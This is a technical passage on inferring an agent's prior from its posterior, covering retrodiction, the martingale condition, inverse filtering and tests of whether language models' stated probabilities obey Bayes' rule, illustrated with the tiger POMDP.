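An analyst who can assign a starting probability to each candidate prior can apply Bayes' rule to the candidates. Each candidate's weight is its starting probability multiplied by the probability, under that prior, of the evidence needed to reach the observed posterior. In the tiger problem, an agent with a prior of 0.5 expects a noise on the left with probability 0.50, and an agent with a prior of 0.97 expects a noise on the right with probability 0.17. If the two priors were equally likely beforehand, the prior of 0.5 is now about three times as likely as the prior of 0.97, with a probability of about 75%.

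This calculation shows how confident the analyst should be, unlike the methods that choose a single prior. But it requires a list of the possible observations and their probabilities. If the evidence could have been anything, the analyst knows only that the two agents assigned it probabilities of at most 0.59 and 0.20, and can't calculate the ratio between them from those limits.

The calculation also assumes that the agent's own forecast of the noise, 0.17, is right. That holds only if the tiger is on the left in 97% of the cases where an agent is 97% sure. If the agent's confidence was instead a baseless prejudice, and the tiger was equally likely to be on either side, a noise has a probability of 0.5 on either side whatever the agent believes. Both candidate priors then require equally probable evidence, and the three-to-one advantage disappears. If the analyst knows that the tiger was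 on the right, a noise from that side had a probability of 0.85, and the prior of 0.97 becomes 5.7 times as likely as the other. An analyst looking for prejudice should therefore use the real probabilities of the evidence, as far as anyone knows them, instead of the agent's forecast.

Weighing by evidence also cannot separate priors that an action has merged. All the consistent priors in the three-room example lead to the same predicted belief, so they give the same probability to anything the robot might have observed afterwards, and the analyst's weights don't change. Weighing can help if an observation merged the priors instead. For the agent that looked behind the third of three doors and saw no tiger, a prior of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 gave that result a probability of 1, while a prior of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 gave it a probability of 0.5. If the analyst considered those two priors equally likely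 before, the first is now twice as likely as the second.

### Beliefs the agent could have reached

If the analyst knows the agent's initial belief, they can rule out many priors that fit the latest update, because no sequence of actions and observations leads to them. Suppose the robot was switched on in one of the three rooms with a belief that gave room two zero probability, and has not moved until now. No later observation can have raised that probability, so its prior before walking out was 0.6, 0 and 0.4. The highest-entropy prior would have given room two a probability of 0.3.

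A tiger agent that starts at 0.5 and only listens can reach both 0.5 and 0.97, so knowing its initial belief is not enough to tell which was its prior. Knowing how many times it has listened may help. If it has listened once, its prior was 0.5. If it has listened three times and is now at 0.85, it heard two noises on the left and one on the right. The three possible orders (right-left-left, left-right-left and left-left-right) are equally likely. The agent's belief before the last noise was 0.5 in the two orders that end with "left" and 0.97 in the one that ends with "right", so a prior of 0.5 is twice as likely as 0.97.

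This is less than the three-to-one advantage above because the two priors were not equally likely beforehand. After two noises, an agent has a belief of 0.97 with probability 0.37 and a belief of 0.5 with probability 0.26. These probabilities follow from the known initial belief, so the analyst no longer has to guess how common each prior is.

The agent's policy can rule out every prior but one. In the indefinite version of the game, Kaelbling and colleagues' agent always opens a door when its belief is 0.97. It never listens at that belief, so a belief of 0.85 just after listening must have come from 0.5.

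These deductions require an accurate posterior, or at least some allowance for error, because the reachable beliefs are isolated points and a probe reading of 0.84 instead of 0.85 would match none of them. The deductions also require the initial belief, which may be what the analyst is trying to find.

### Retrodiction

Retrodiction produces a single answer for every process, including processes that destroy all information about the past. It starts from a reference prior and works out what someone who held it should conclude about the earlier state from information about the later one. If that person learns the later state s′ exactly, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each earlier state s:

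R(s | s′) = r(s) T(s′ | s, a) ÷ Σᵤ r(u) T(s′ | u, a)

Here r is the reference prior, T holds the usual transition probabilities, and the sum runs over all the earlier states u.

Often the information about the later state is uncertain as well. In 1965 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases, which averages the answers from Bayes' rule and weights each by the current probability of that later state. With p(s′) for those probabilities, the retrodicted belief is

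Σ R(s | s′) p(s′), summed over the later states s′

Aw, Buscemi and Scarani (2021), in *Fluctuation Theorems with Retrodiction rather than Reverse Processes*, give the example of a patient whose doctor reports a definite test result but looks so tired that he may have misread it. The patient has to average over what the sheet might really show. Buscemi and Scarani (2021), in *Fluctuation theorems from Bayesian retrodiction*, explain that Jeffrey's rule, which Jeffrey regarded as an addition to Bayes' rule, follows from Bayes' rule when the uncertain evidence bears on the earlier state only through the later one. The example meets this condition because the doctor's tiredness affects how he reads the sheet but has no direct connection with whether the patient is ill.

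In the two-state world described above, the state switches with probability 0.1 at each step. An agent has a predicted belief of 0.70 in one state, and the analyst uses a reference prior of 0.5 for each. The earlier state was the favoured one with probability 0.9 if the later state is the favoured one, and with probability 0.1 if it is not. The retrodicted belief in the favoured state is therefore 0.70 × 0.9 + 0.30 × 0.1 = 0.66.

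The agent cannot have held a belief of 0.66, because running it forward gives 0.66 × 0.9 + 0.34 × 0.1 = 0.628, not 0.70. The only prior that leads to 0.70 is 0.75. A possible switch makes an agent less certain, so undoing its effect raises the belief from 0.70 to 0.75. Retrodiction lowers it to 0.66 instead, because it treats the 0.70 as uncertain evidence about the later state, and the possible switch makes that evidence even weaker about the earlier state.

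Jeffrey's rule fails to recover the prior here because the rule is justified only when the agent's new information about the earlier state comes through the later one. The agent has not observed the later state. It calculated the 0.70 from what it already believed about the earlier state.

Other reference priors give other answers:

| Reference prior | Retrodicted belief | Result of running it forward |
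|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.77 |

Only a reference of 0.75 leads to a belief that passes the check, and an analyst who knew to choose it would already have the answer. In this example, the analyst can approach 0.75 by using each retrodicted belief as the next reference. Starting from 0.50, this gives 0.66, 0.72, 0.74 and so on. But the two-state formula gives 0.75 in a single step.

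Retrodiction is doing what its theorists designed it to do, as their list of requirements makes clear. Parzygnat and Buscemi (2023), in *Axioms for retrodiction*, propose seven:

1. The result is a valid process, which for ordinary probabilities means that it contains no negative numbers and its probabilities add up to one.
2. It takes the prediction made from the reference prior back to the reference prior.
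3. Retrodicting a process that does nothing also does nothing.
4. Retrodicting a fully reversible process gives its inverse, whatever the reference prior.
5. Retrodicting twice gives the original process.
6. For two processes in sequence, one can retrodict the later process and then the earlier one.
7. For two independent systems, one can retrodict each separately.

Parzygnat and Buscemi stress that the requirement about predictions guarantees only that retrodiction will recover the reference prior. If the agent started from a different belief, retrodiction may not recover it. Ordinary inversion, by contrast, recovers every prior in the switching world, but its table contains 1.125 and −0.125, so it breaks the rule about valid processes.

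Aw and colleagues prove that the two methods agree only when the process is a permutation, which reshuffles the states. To undo the process for every prior, retrodiction must never assign probability to the wrong earlier state. The probability it assigns to a wrong state is a sum of terms, each multiplying the chance of reaching some later state from the right earlier state by the chance of reaching it from the wrong one. No term can be negative, so the sum is zero only if every term is zero, which means that no later state can be reached from two earlier states. If there are equally many earlier and later states, the process must then be a permutation. Aw and colleagues also show that permutations are the only processes for which the choice of reference prior makes no difference.

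The tiger problem contains both extremes. After the agent listens, retrodiction returns the predicted belief unchanged, as inversion does. After the agent opens a door, retrodiction returns the analyst's reference prior. That prior may be a reasonable judgement about where the tiger used to be, but it contains no information about the agent.

When an action merges states without randomness, the retrodicted belief does pass the forward check. In the three-room example with a reference of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, retrodiction gives 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the same as choosing the closest prior. Each room leads to only one place, so all the probability that retrodiction moves from the hall back to the rooms returns to the hall when the action is applied. The result is a possible prior, but the five-to-one split between the first two rooms still comes from the reference.

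An analyst can also properly use retrodiction to study an agent, by taking the agent's real prior as the reference and starting from its posterior. The result is the smoothed belief. In the umbrella example, Jeffrey's rule gives 0.818 × 0.7 + 0.182 × 0.3 = 0.63 for rain on day 0, which matches the earlier calculation. The rule applies here because the guard's observation concerned only the weather on day 1.

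### Choosing the reference prior

Physicists often use the steady state, the distribution that the process leaves unchanged, as the reference prior. Buscemi and Scarani consider this natural for studying irreversibility, because a system that starts in its steady state looks the same before and after. The alternative is a uniform prior, which Aw and colleagues prove minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between prediction and retrodiction, averaged over all possible starting distributions. They also found that neither prior is best in general when the measure is how often prediction and retrodiction agree on the most likely pair of earlier and later states.

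The two references can give noticeably different answers. In the first food box in Wu and colleagues' test, food appears at a rate of 0.15 and disappears at a rate of 0.05, so the box contains food 75% of the time in the long run. Suppose an agent that knows these rates has a predicted belief of 0.70 that the box contains food. Retrodiction puts the belief one step earlier at 0.71 with the steady state as the reference, and at 0.62 with an even spread. The agent's actual prior was (0.70 − 0.15) ÷ 0.80 = 0.69.

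The steady state comes close here because the agent's belief was already near the long-run frequency. That may often be true of an experienced agent in a familiar place, but it would be a poor assumption about an agent that had just looked in the box.

### What the analyst has added

Every method that reports one prior out of many relies on something not in the posterior. This is harmless when the analyst only wants a convenient starting point for a simulation, but it is a serious problem when someone uses the reconstructed prior to explain the agent. Suppose an analyst uses a reference prior of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 for the three rooms, reports that the robot had favoured room one, and then uses that preference to explain the robot's route. The preference came from the analyst's choice of reference, and a different reference prior would have explained a different route equally well.

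Defenders of retrodiction can answer that their rule is not arbitrary. In *Inevitability of the Petz transpose map*, Surace, Li and Buscemi (2026) prove that for quantum systems only one rule both takes each prediction back to its reference prior and meets four of the requirements listed above (those about reversible processes, double retrodiction, sequences and independent systems). That rule is a quantum version of Bayes' rule, and it reduces to the ordinary version when the quantities involved behave classically. The theorem is a strong reason to use this rule for retrodiction, but it does not answer the objection, because the analyst still has to supply the reference prior for each problem, as Surace and colleagues acknowledge. It also leaves open whether retrodiction is the right way to recover an agent's belief, and the switching world shows that it generally isn't.

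Another reply is that nobody can avoid choosing a reference prior. Parzygnat and Buscemi observe that earlier proposals for reversing a process without a prior often assumed one implicitly. Some covered only processes that leave a uniform distribution unchanged, which amounts to using that distribution as the reference. This is a fair warning to analysts who believe that a method such as maximum entropy is neutral. But it applies only to those who insist on a single answer, since an analyst who reports every consistent prior has not chosen a reference.

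The most persuasive defence is that a reference prior can come from evidence. Aw, Onggadinata and colleagues (2023), in *Quantum Bayesian Inference in Quasiprobability Representations*, describe it as a best guess made in advance, and data can inform that guess. If the robot's manufacturer has logged the beliefs of hundreds of similar robots in the same building, the analyst can take the reference from some of the logs and test the method on the rest. The reconstructed prior is then an ordinary statistical estimate with a measurable error rate.

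Even then, an average over many agents may describe none of them. If five in six robots had been certain of room one over room two, and the rest certain of the reverse, the logs would contain the same five-to-one ratio as if every robot had been unsure. The analyst would do better to keep the two kinds of robot as separate candidates, with probabilities of five sixths and one sixth, than to report a prior of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 that no robot held.

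Without such records, the analyst can repeat the calculation with several reference priors and see which results change. In the three-room example, the robot's belief in room three is 0.4 under every reference that allows all three rooms, but the split of the remaining 0.6 between rooms one and two depends entirely on the reference chosen.

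## Using several posteriors to narrow the answer

When one posterior fits several priors, an analyst can choose among them only by making further assumptions. More posteriors from the same agent, or from agents that started with the same belief, can make some of those assumptions unnecessary. They can also show that an agent doesn't update by Bayes' rule, which a single posterior rarely does.

### The average of the posteriors

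Suppose an agent thinks the tiger is on the left with probability 0.7 and is about to listen. It expects a noise on the left with probability 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.64, and that noise would raise its belief to 0.93. A noise on the right, with probability 0.36, would lower it to 0.29. The weighted average of these two possible beliefs is 0.64 × 0.93 + 0.36 × 0.29 = 0.70, which equals the prior, as Huttegger proved it must.

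This holds for any number of states and observations. Let p(s) be the predicted belief in state s. Bayes' rule makes the posterior after observation o equal to O(o | s) p(s) ÷ Pr(o). Weighting it by Pr(o) cancels the divisor, so the weighted sum over all the observations is

Σₒ Pr(o) × b′(s | o) = Σₒ O(o | s) p(s) = p(s)

The last step works because the probabilities of all possible observations add up to one in every state. It follows that an agent cannot expect its own belief to move in a particular direction, which probability theorists call the martingale condition. If an action changed the state before the observation, the average gives the predicted belief, and the analyst still has to undo the action's effect to recover the prior.

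The calculation doesn't use the observation probabilities O, so an analyst who has the posteriors and their weights can find the prior without knowing how accurate the agent thinks its hearing is. *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2020) reviews the Splitting Lemma, a classical result that for a single agent the martingale condition is sufficient as well as necessary. Any set of weighted posteriors that averages to the prior could have come from some kind of evidence. The weights are therefore essential, because without them the posteriors of 0.93 and 0.29 fit every prior between them. For example, an agent that started at 0.5 would reach the same two beliefs if it thought that a left noise had probability 0.61 with the tiger on the left and 0.05 with the tiger on the right.

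The weights must also be the agent's own probabilities. Using the actual frequency of each noise instead gives the wrong answer if the agent's prior doesn't match the world. Suppose the agent starts at 0.5, but the tiger is on the left in 70% of games. The agent ends at 0.85 in the 64% of games where it hears a left noise, and at 0.15 in the rest. Its average posterior over many games is 0.60, which is neither its prior nor the true frequency.

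### Asking what others would believe

One way to learn the weights is to ask experts for them. Libgober (2023), in *Identifying Wisdom (of the Crowd)*, considers experts who share a prior and receive separate signals of the same kind, such as doctors who each examine the same patient. Each expert reports a belief about the state and how likely a randomly chosen colleague is to hold each possible belief. The experts do not need to remember their prior or be able to describe how their signals work.

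Suppose many listeners stand in front of the tiger's doors. They all start at 0.7, and each hears a separate noise. Their answers would be:

| Noise heard | Belief that the tiger is on the left | Probability that another listener heard "left" |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Right | 0.29 | 0.35 |

A listener's answer in the last column is a weighted average of two unknowns: the probability x of a left noise when the tiger is on the left, and the probability y of a left noise when it is on the right. The weights are the listener's beliefs about where the tiger is. The table therefore gives two equations, 0.93x + 0.07y = 0.80 and 0.29x + 0.71y = 0.35, so x = 0.85 and y = 0.15. When there are more possible signals than states, there are more equations than unknowns, and the analyst solves them by ordinary linear regression. Repeating this for each signal recovers the whole information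 structure, which is the probability of every signal in every state.

The martingale condition then gives the prior. If the tiger is on the left, listeners' average belief in "left" is 0.85 × 0.93 + 0.15 × 0.29 = 0.83, and if it is on the right, the average is 0.39. The mean of these two averages, weighted by the prior, must equal the prior probability of "left", p. So p = 0.83p + 0.39(1 − p), which gives p = 0.70. With more states, the same condition makes the prior an eigenvector of a matrix, meaning here that the matrix leaves the prior unchanged.

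Libgober shows that one can still recover the prior when there are fewer signals than states, but may not be able to recover the information structure. The method fails if the signals always reveal which of two groups of states contains the true state. The experts' answers then determine the prior within each group, but not the prior probability of each group.

The shared prior is a strong assumption, but the two kinds of answer can be used to test it. Suppose half the possible signals lead to a belief of 1/4 and the other half to 3/4, and each expert expects 9/16 of the others to agree with them. The regression gives signals that are right 5/8 of the time, which looks reasonable. But signals that weak would move an expert from 1/2 only to 3/8 or 5/8, and no other common prior produces the reported beliefs. The answers do fit if the experts who ended at 1/4 started at 5/14 and the others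 started at 9/14. Libgober proves that if experts may have different priors, some set of priors fits any answers.

An analyst can ensure that copies of a software agent share a prior by running them from the same saved state, then giving each copy different evidence. But an analyst with that much access may be able to ask a copy for its belief before giving it any evidence, which is simpler.

### Learning the agent's model from a series of beliefs

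A series of posteriors from one agent over time contains most of its priors, because each posterior is the next step's prior. The series can also reveal the agent's model. In the inverse filtering problem of Mattila and colleagues, the analyst sees only the agent's beliefs and has to recover the transition probabilities, the observation probabilities and the observations. The agent watches the world without acting on it, so the model is a hidden Markov model rather than a POMDP.

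For each possible observation y, the agent's update depends on a single table M_y, whose entry for an earlier state s and a later state s′ is O(y | s′) × T(s′ | s). Applying the table to the old belief and rescaling gives the new one. As in the linear programme for a single update, multiplying by the rescaling factor removes the division, so every pair of consecutive beliefs provides linear equations about the entries of one table. The algorithm uses them as follows:

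1. Write down the equations for every pair of consecutive beliefs.
2. Find a table for each pair that satisfies its equations, while penalising differences between the tables. The penalty pushes pairs that involved the same observation towards the same table.
3. Sort the resulting tables into as many clusters as there are possible observations.
4. Within each cluster, combine the equations of the most typical pairs until only one table, apart from its scale, satisfies them all.
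5. Split the tables into transition and observation probabilities. The requirement that probabilities add up to one fixes the unknown scales.
6. For each pair, check which observation carries the earlier belief to the later one. This recovers the sequence of observations, though only under arbitrary labels. The analyst learns that the agent perceived the same thing at steps 3 and 8, but not that it was a growl.

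With three states, each table has nine entries but only eight unknowns if its scale is left open. Each pair of beliefs before and after an update gives two independent equations, so four updates with the same observation can be enough to find the eight unknowns. This requires three of the four beliefs before the updates to be linearly independent, and the fourth to be a linear combination of those three with no zero coefficients.

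Mattila and colleagues prove that the answer is unique if every transition and observation probability is above zero and both tables of probabilities have full column rank, meaning that no column is a linear combination of the others. The first condition ensures that the agent never gives zero probability to what it observes, so the update is always defined. It also keeps the agent from permanently ruling out a state, after which its beliefs would no longer show how it treats that state.

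The rank assumption excludes models that an analyst couldn't distinguish using any series of beliefs. Suppose the next state doesn't depend on the present one. If an agent considers both states equally likely at each step and thinks its hearing is 85% accurate, its posterior that the tiger is on the left is always 0.85 or 0.15. Another agent has the same posteriors if it expects "left" 70% of the time and gives a left noise a probability of 0.954 when the tiger is on the left and 0.393 when it is on the right. The agents' predicted beliefs are 0.5 and 0.7, but the analyst sees identical posteriors. The analyst also can't distinguish a growl from a roar if they have the same likelihood ratio, because they change the agent's belief in the same way. The rank assumption therefore doesn't allow more possible observations than states.

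In simulations, Mattila and colleagues tested a world with five states in a ring, where the state moves to one of its two neighbours at each step, and three possible observations. They ran 100 trials for each length of series and counted a trial as a success if the errors in both tables were below 0.001. The algorithm usually succeeded with around 50 posteriors, although their rough theoretical estimate was 375. It did almost as well as a version that was given the observations. Results were similar for a world with three states. Many of the ring's transition probabilities are zero, so positive transition probabilities are not strictly necessary. The algorithm failed when an observation was too rare, when the beliefs were not varied enough, or when the sorting in steps 2 and 3 went wrong.

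With the recovered model, the analyst can go back one step before the recording began. Undoing the update that produced the first recorded belief, under each of the three possible observations, gives at most three candidate priors, because the rank assumption ensures that each observation leads to at most one.

But the algorithm used exact posteriors. If the posteriors are rounded to two decimals or decoded with a probe, the equations in step 4 will usually have no common solution. An analyst would then need an approximate fit, and the figure of 50 does not indicate how many posteriors that would require.

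### Many answers from one prior

Psychologists face a different version of the problem. They rarely see a whole posterior, but they can ask for hundreds of estimates. Paninski (2005), in *Nonparametric inference of prior probabilities from Bayes-optimal behavior*, assumes that a person gives the best estimate according to their posterior, and that the experimenter knows both the likelihood of the evidence and the loss function, which measures how bad each error is. Each answer then limits what the prior could have been. If the person minimises the average squared error, the best estimate is the mean of the posterior, and each answer gives one linear equation:

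Σ_θ prior(θ) × Pr(data | θ) × (θ − answer) = 0

Suppose a person knows that a coin lands tails with probability 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. Before any flips, they put the probability of tails at 0.5. This shows that they consider 0.2 and 0.8 equally likely, but the prior on each could be anything from 0 to 0.5. After one flip lands tails, they put the probability of tails on the next flip at 0.6. Only one prior fits both answers, and it assigns about 0.28 to 0.2, 0.44 to 0.5 and 0.28 to 0.8.

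With a finer scale of possible values, many priors fit a few answers. Some of these priors are implausible, and Paninski picks a smooth one. The analyst supplies the smoothness, as with other rules for choosing a single prior. In his simulation, a person who expected coins to be unfair in one direction or the other watched 150 flips and estimated the probability of tails after each. The method recovered the two peaks of this person's prior and tracked the posterior as it narrowed. It can also show that no prior explains the answers, in which case the person isn't giving the best estimates under the assumed likelihood and loss.

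Paninski says the assumptions that most need relaxing are that the likelihood and the loss are known, but the problem is much harder without them. A Bayesian agent chooses its answer by multiplying the prior, the likelihood and the loss at each state and adding up the results. Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar (2014), in *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception*, point out that changes to these three factors can cancel. For example, if an agent doubles its prior odds on "left" but cares half as much about errors when the tiger is on the left, its choices stay the same.

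Acerbi and colleagues tested how much this matters by simulating people whose priors they knew, then working out which other descriptions would fit the same data. In one task, people see an interval of time and try to reproduce it. With 500 trials on short intervals and 500 on long ones, the analysis recovered the mean of the prior fairly well but made the prior much too narrow, because it confused noise in perceiving the interval with noise in pressing the button. Dropping the long intervals and doubling the trials on the short ones helped only slightly. Measuring the noise in people's movements separately helped a lot. Of the four designs compared, the one with this separate measurement had a 79% chance of giving the most accurate prior for the short intervals, against 6% for the original.

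Their other task concerned the speed of moving objects, which people seem to expect to be low. The analysis recovered the shape of this prior well, even without assuming that people know how noisy their own vision is. So whether an analyst can separate the prior from the rest of the model depends on the task, and simulation can show whether a task allows it before anyone collects data. *Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Cognition* gives a more positive result, proving that under broad conditions the prior, likelihood and loss can all be recovered in principle, though reliable recovery often requires data from several levels of noise.

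### When a biased update looks like a prior

Varying the evidence also helps when the agent may not follow Bayes' rule. Suppose an agent starts at 0.5 and hears a noise on the left, but gives evidence too little weight. It multiplies its odds by 2.4, the square root of the likelihood ratio of 5.7, and ends at 0.70. An analyst who assumes exact updating divides the posterior odds by 5.7 and reports a prior of 0.30. As with the agent that overestimated its hearing, rerunning the update doesn't reveal the mistake.

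Other evidence would have separated the two explanations:

| Evidence | Starts at 0.5, uses the square root | Starts at 0.30, updates exactly |
|---|---|---|
| One noise on the left | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| One noise on the right | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Two noises on the left | 0.85 | 0.93 |

With many readings, the analyst can fit a regression. The log-odds of a belief b are log(b ÷ (1 − b)), and on this scale Bayes' rule is simple addition. A common way to allow for bias is to give each term a weight:

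posterior log-odds = α × prior log-odds + β × log likelihood ratio

An exact Bayesian has α = β = 1. The agent above has β = 0.5, because taking a square root halves a logarithm. If the analyst collects posteriors that started from the same unknown prior and plots their log-odds against the log likelihood ratio, the slope of the line through them is β, and its height where that ratio is zero is α times the prior log-odds. For this agent, the log likelihood ratio is −1.73 for a right noise and 1.73 for a left one, and the corresponding posterior log-odds are −0.87 and 0.87. The slope is 0.5 and the line passes through the origin, so the prior was 0.5.

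The analyst can infer the prior without knowing why β is below one. An agent that updates exactly but believes its hearing is only 70% accurate would produce almost the same line, and the analyst would infer the same prior from it.

The weight on the prior, α, is harder to estimate because these posteriors determine only the product of α and the prior log-odds. An agent that started at 0.7 and gave its prior half weight would look like one that started at 0.6 and gave it full weight. To estimate α, the analyst needs updates from known and varied priors, which a series of beliefs can supply. If the agent at 0.70 hears another noise on the left, it moves to 0.85 if α is 1 but only to 0.79 if α is 0.5.

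*Two base rates, two weights* (2026) describes a related ambiguity in research on human judgement. Psychologists use "conservatism" for people's tendency to revise their beliefs too little, but this pattern alone doesn't show whether they give too much weight to the prior or too little to the evidence. Suppose an agent with a prior of 0.8 hears a noise on the right and moves to 0.63, where Bayes' rule gives 0.41. It may have given the evidence half its proper weight, or it may have multiplied its prior log-odds by 1.6.

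Even two weights may not be enough to describe how a person updates. *Fooling Yourself* (2026) fits a regression of this kind to people's stated probabilities after a series of signals, each 1.5 times as likely in one state as in the other. It rejects exact Bayesian updating in all three versions of the experiment. People gave a signal more weight when it confirmed what they already believed. For such a person β depends on the prior, so an analyst who fits a single slope will get a distorted estimate of the prior.

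### Do language models' stated beliefs follow Bayes' rule?

An analyst can ask a language model as many questions as needed, so language models are good candidates for these methods. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 test whether the models' stated probabilities have the properties the methods require.

The probabilities must first be consistent with one another at a single time. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) proposes testing this with forecasting questions about related events. Two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability, the probabilities of all the possible outcomes should add up to one, and an event should never be less probable than a special case of it. The paper proposes asking the questions both in separate conversations and together in one, since a model may be consistent within a conversation but not across conversations. A regression that combines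 answers from separate conversations depends on consistency across them.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) finds strong evidence of incoherence when models are asked about single events in separate queries. The prompt shows an asset's returns for the previous 60 days, and the events are possible values of the next day's return. Coherence depends on the prompt, and adding information such as headlines can reduce it. Averaging repeated answers helps only modestly, so most of the incoherence is not random error.

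*Latent Coherence* (2026) tests the law of total probability, which says that an event's probability is the average of its probabilities under each possible state, weighted by the belief in each state. The divisor in Bayes' rule and the equations in Libgober's regression rely on this law. Across seven frontier models, coherence varied about 4.5-fold. Persistent failures were specific to particular questions and unrelated to how long the model reasoned, so a correction estimated from one set of questions may not apply to another.

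*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) measures the correlation between the updates that models make and the updates that Bayes' rule prescribes. In five model families, the correlation rises with model size and with scores on standard benchmarks. This is encouraging, but inverting the beliefs requires the slope between the two sets of updates, because a correlation ignores scale. If both updates are in log-odds, the agent that halves all its evidence has a correlation of 1, but exact inversion still turns its prior of 0.5 into 0.30.

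*BASIL* (2025) asks a model for its prior, its posterior, the probability of the evidence, and the probability of the evidence if the claim is true and if it is false. It then calculates a posterior using Bayes' rule, clips it to between 0 and 1, and compares it with the stated posterior. Clipping hides any calculated value above 1, which would show that the stated numbers contradict each other. An analyst could also use the same answers to test reversal directly, by reconstructing the prior from the posterior and the likelihoods and comparing it with the stated prior.

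That test needs usable likelihoods, which models don't always give. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeats a set of psychology experiments with a Claude model and GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. In one experiment, both models stated posteriors close to those implied by their own priors and likelihoods. In another, 99.0% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 95.6% of Claude's were infinite, because the models assigned the evidence zero probability under one of the hypotheses. An infinite ratio turns every prior above zero into a posterior of 1, so the posterior can't show which of those priors the model held. If a model states an infinite ratio and a posterior of 0.95, no prior is consistent with both.

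*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that asking a model directly for a log likelihood ratio produces inflated values, often with the wrong sign. Suppose a model gives an outcome a probability of 0.85 after treating the evidence as twice as likely if that outcome occurs, but its stated ratio is 10. Its prior was 0.74, but an analyst who used the stated ratio would calculate 0.36. The study gets better forecasts by asking the model to rate, from 0 to 10, how typical the evidence would be under each outcome, and converting the two ratings into a ratio. Better forecasts don't show that these are the ratios the model uses when it updates without help.

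The martingale condition offers a test that needs no likelihoods. Under this condition, an agent can't expect its belief to move in a particular direction, so its prior shouldn't predict the direction of its update. *Martingale Score* (2025) takes a model's immediate answer as the prior and its answer after long reasoning or new evidence as the posterior, then regresses the change on the prior. A positive slope means that high probabilities tend to rise and low ones to fall, which the paper interprets as entrenchment. The slope could also be positive because the model's priors are underconfident, since the condition holds under the agent's own probabilities, which may not match how often claims are true. If a model assigns 60% to claims that are true 80% of the time, and 40% to claims that are true 20% of the time, good evidence will on average raise the first probability and lower the second,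 even if every update follows Bayes' rule exactly.

*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) avoids this difficulty by conditioning only on answers the model itself generates. As these answers accumulate, the model's belief may vary, but it shouldn't shift systematically. If a model fails this test, its belief is shifting without outside evidence, and an analyst who works backward as if evidence had caused the shift will wrongly attribute the drift to the prior.

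Given these results, we can't assume that a language model updates exactly by Bayes' rule, but it may still be possible to reconstruct its prior. A safer procedure is to estimate the model's weight on evidence, β, from similar questions with known priors, then carry the uncertainty in β through the calculation. Suppose a model gives its prior full weight and reports 0.70 after a left noise. If β is between 0.4 and 0.6, the prior was between 0.46 and 0.54. If β varies so much between questions that it could be anywhere from 0 to 1, the prior could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.70.

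## Going back many steps

An analyst can recover an older belief by treating the prior from one reversal as the posterior of the update before it, and repeating. This works for a history of any length if the posterior is exact, the record of actions and observations is complete, and the prior at every step is unique.

The analyst can also reverse the whole history at once. Multiplying the tables of transition and observation probabilities for successive steps gives one table for the history, because the analyst can rescale once at the end. The linear programme for a single update then finds the range of initial beliefs that fit the final posterior. If one step destroys all information about the past, as opening a door does in the tiger problem, the combined table does too.

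### How errors grow

In the earlier example, the world has two states and switches between them with probability 0.1 at each step. If the observations are uninformative, each step multiplies the distance between the agent's belief and 0.5 by 0.8. Ten steps multiply it by 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107, so reversing them multiplies any error in the posterior by 1 ÷ 0.107, or about 9.

An agent that starts at 0.78 has a belief of 0.53 after ten such steps. An analyst who misreads this as 0.54 will infer an initial belief of 0.87. Even an agent that was certain at the start should now be at 0.554, so no initial belief is consistent with a reading of 0.56.

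The error grows because the tiger moves. In the original tiger game, where the tiger stays in place, undoing ten noises does not change the size of an error in the log-odds.

### When the observations are unknown

An analyst who doesn't know what the agent heard has to try every possible noise at every step. Ten steps with two possible noises give 1,024 sequences, and unknown actions multiply that number. If the tiger can move, an older noise counts for less than a recent one, so a left and a right noise no longer cancel exactly. As a result, fewer sequences lead to the same belief than in the original game.

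Many candidate noise sequences can be ruled out because they require an impossible prior. With a switching probability of 0.1 and hearing that is 85% accurate, a belief above 0.61 can only follow a noise on the left, and a belief below 0.39 can only follow one on the right. Between those values, either noise is possible. For a posterior of exactly 0.85, there are 1,024 possible sequences over the previous ten steps, and all but four require an impossible belief at some step. Those four give initial beliefs of 0.35, 0.44, 0.56 and 0.65.

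This pruning requires the analyst to know the posterior very precisely. If the posterior is 0.85, the candidates for the belief five steps earlier are 0.17 and 0.83. If it is 0.86, they are 0.07, 0.29 and 0.94. An analyst who can't distinguish 0.85 from 0.86 can't rule out any of these five values, and so learns almost nothing about the earlier belief.

### Why agents forget where they started

Errors in the inferred belief grow with each step back because updating shrinks the differences between beliefs. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (2026) describes a filter, or belief update, as stable if it forgets its initialisation, meaning that beliefs that start far apart become close after repeated updates.

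Suppose two agents in the switching world start with beliefs of 0.1 and 0.9 and then receive the same evidence. The gap between their beliefs, initially 0.8, shrinks as follows:

| What both agents hear | Gap after five steps | Gap after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing informative | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Left and right noises in turn | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Only left noises | 0.0006 | Less than 0.0001 |

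An observation can move two agents' beliefs further apart. If one agent's belief is 0.97 and another's is 0.85, a noise on the right moves them to 0.85 and 0.50, which nearly triples the gap. A proof that agents forget has to show that such increases are temporary.

One approach relies on the movement of the world. *Sublinear Regret for Learning POMDPs* (2021) gives a bound for every sequence of actions and observations, under assumptions that include a positive probability for every transition. If ε is the smallest of these probabilities, the distance between two beliefs after t steps is at most

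2(1 − ε) ÷ ε × (1 − ε ÷ (1 − ε))ᵗ × the initial distance

For the switching world, ε is 0.1 and the bound after t steps is 18 × 0.889ᵗ times the initial distance. The bound is useless after ten steps, when it is still 5.5 times the initial distance. After 50 steps, it guarantees that the distance is at most a twentieth of its initial value. So if two posteriors differ by 0.01 after 50 steps, the initial beliefs must have been at least 0.2 apart, whatever the agent observed.

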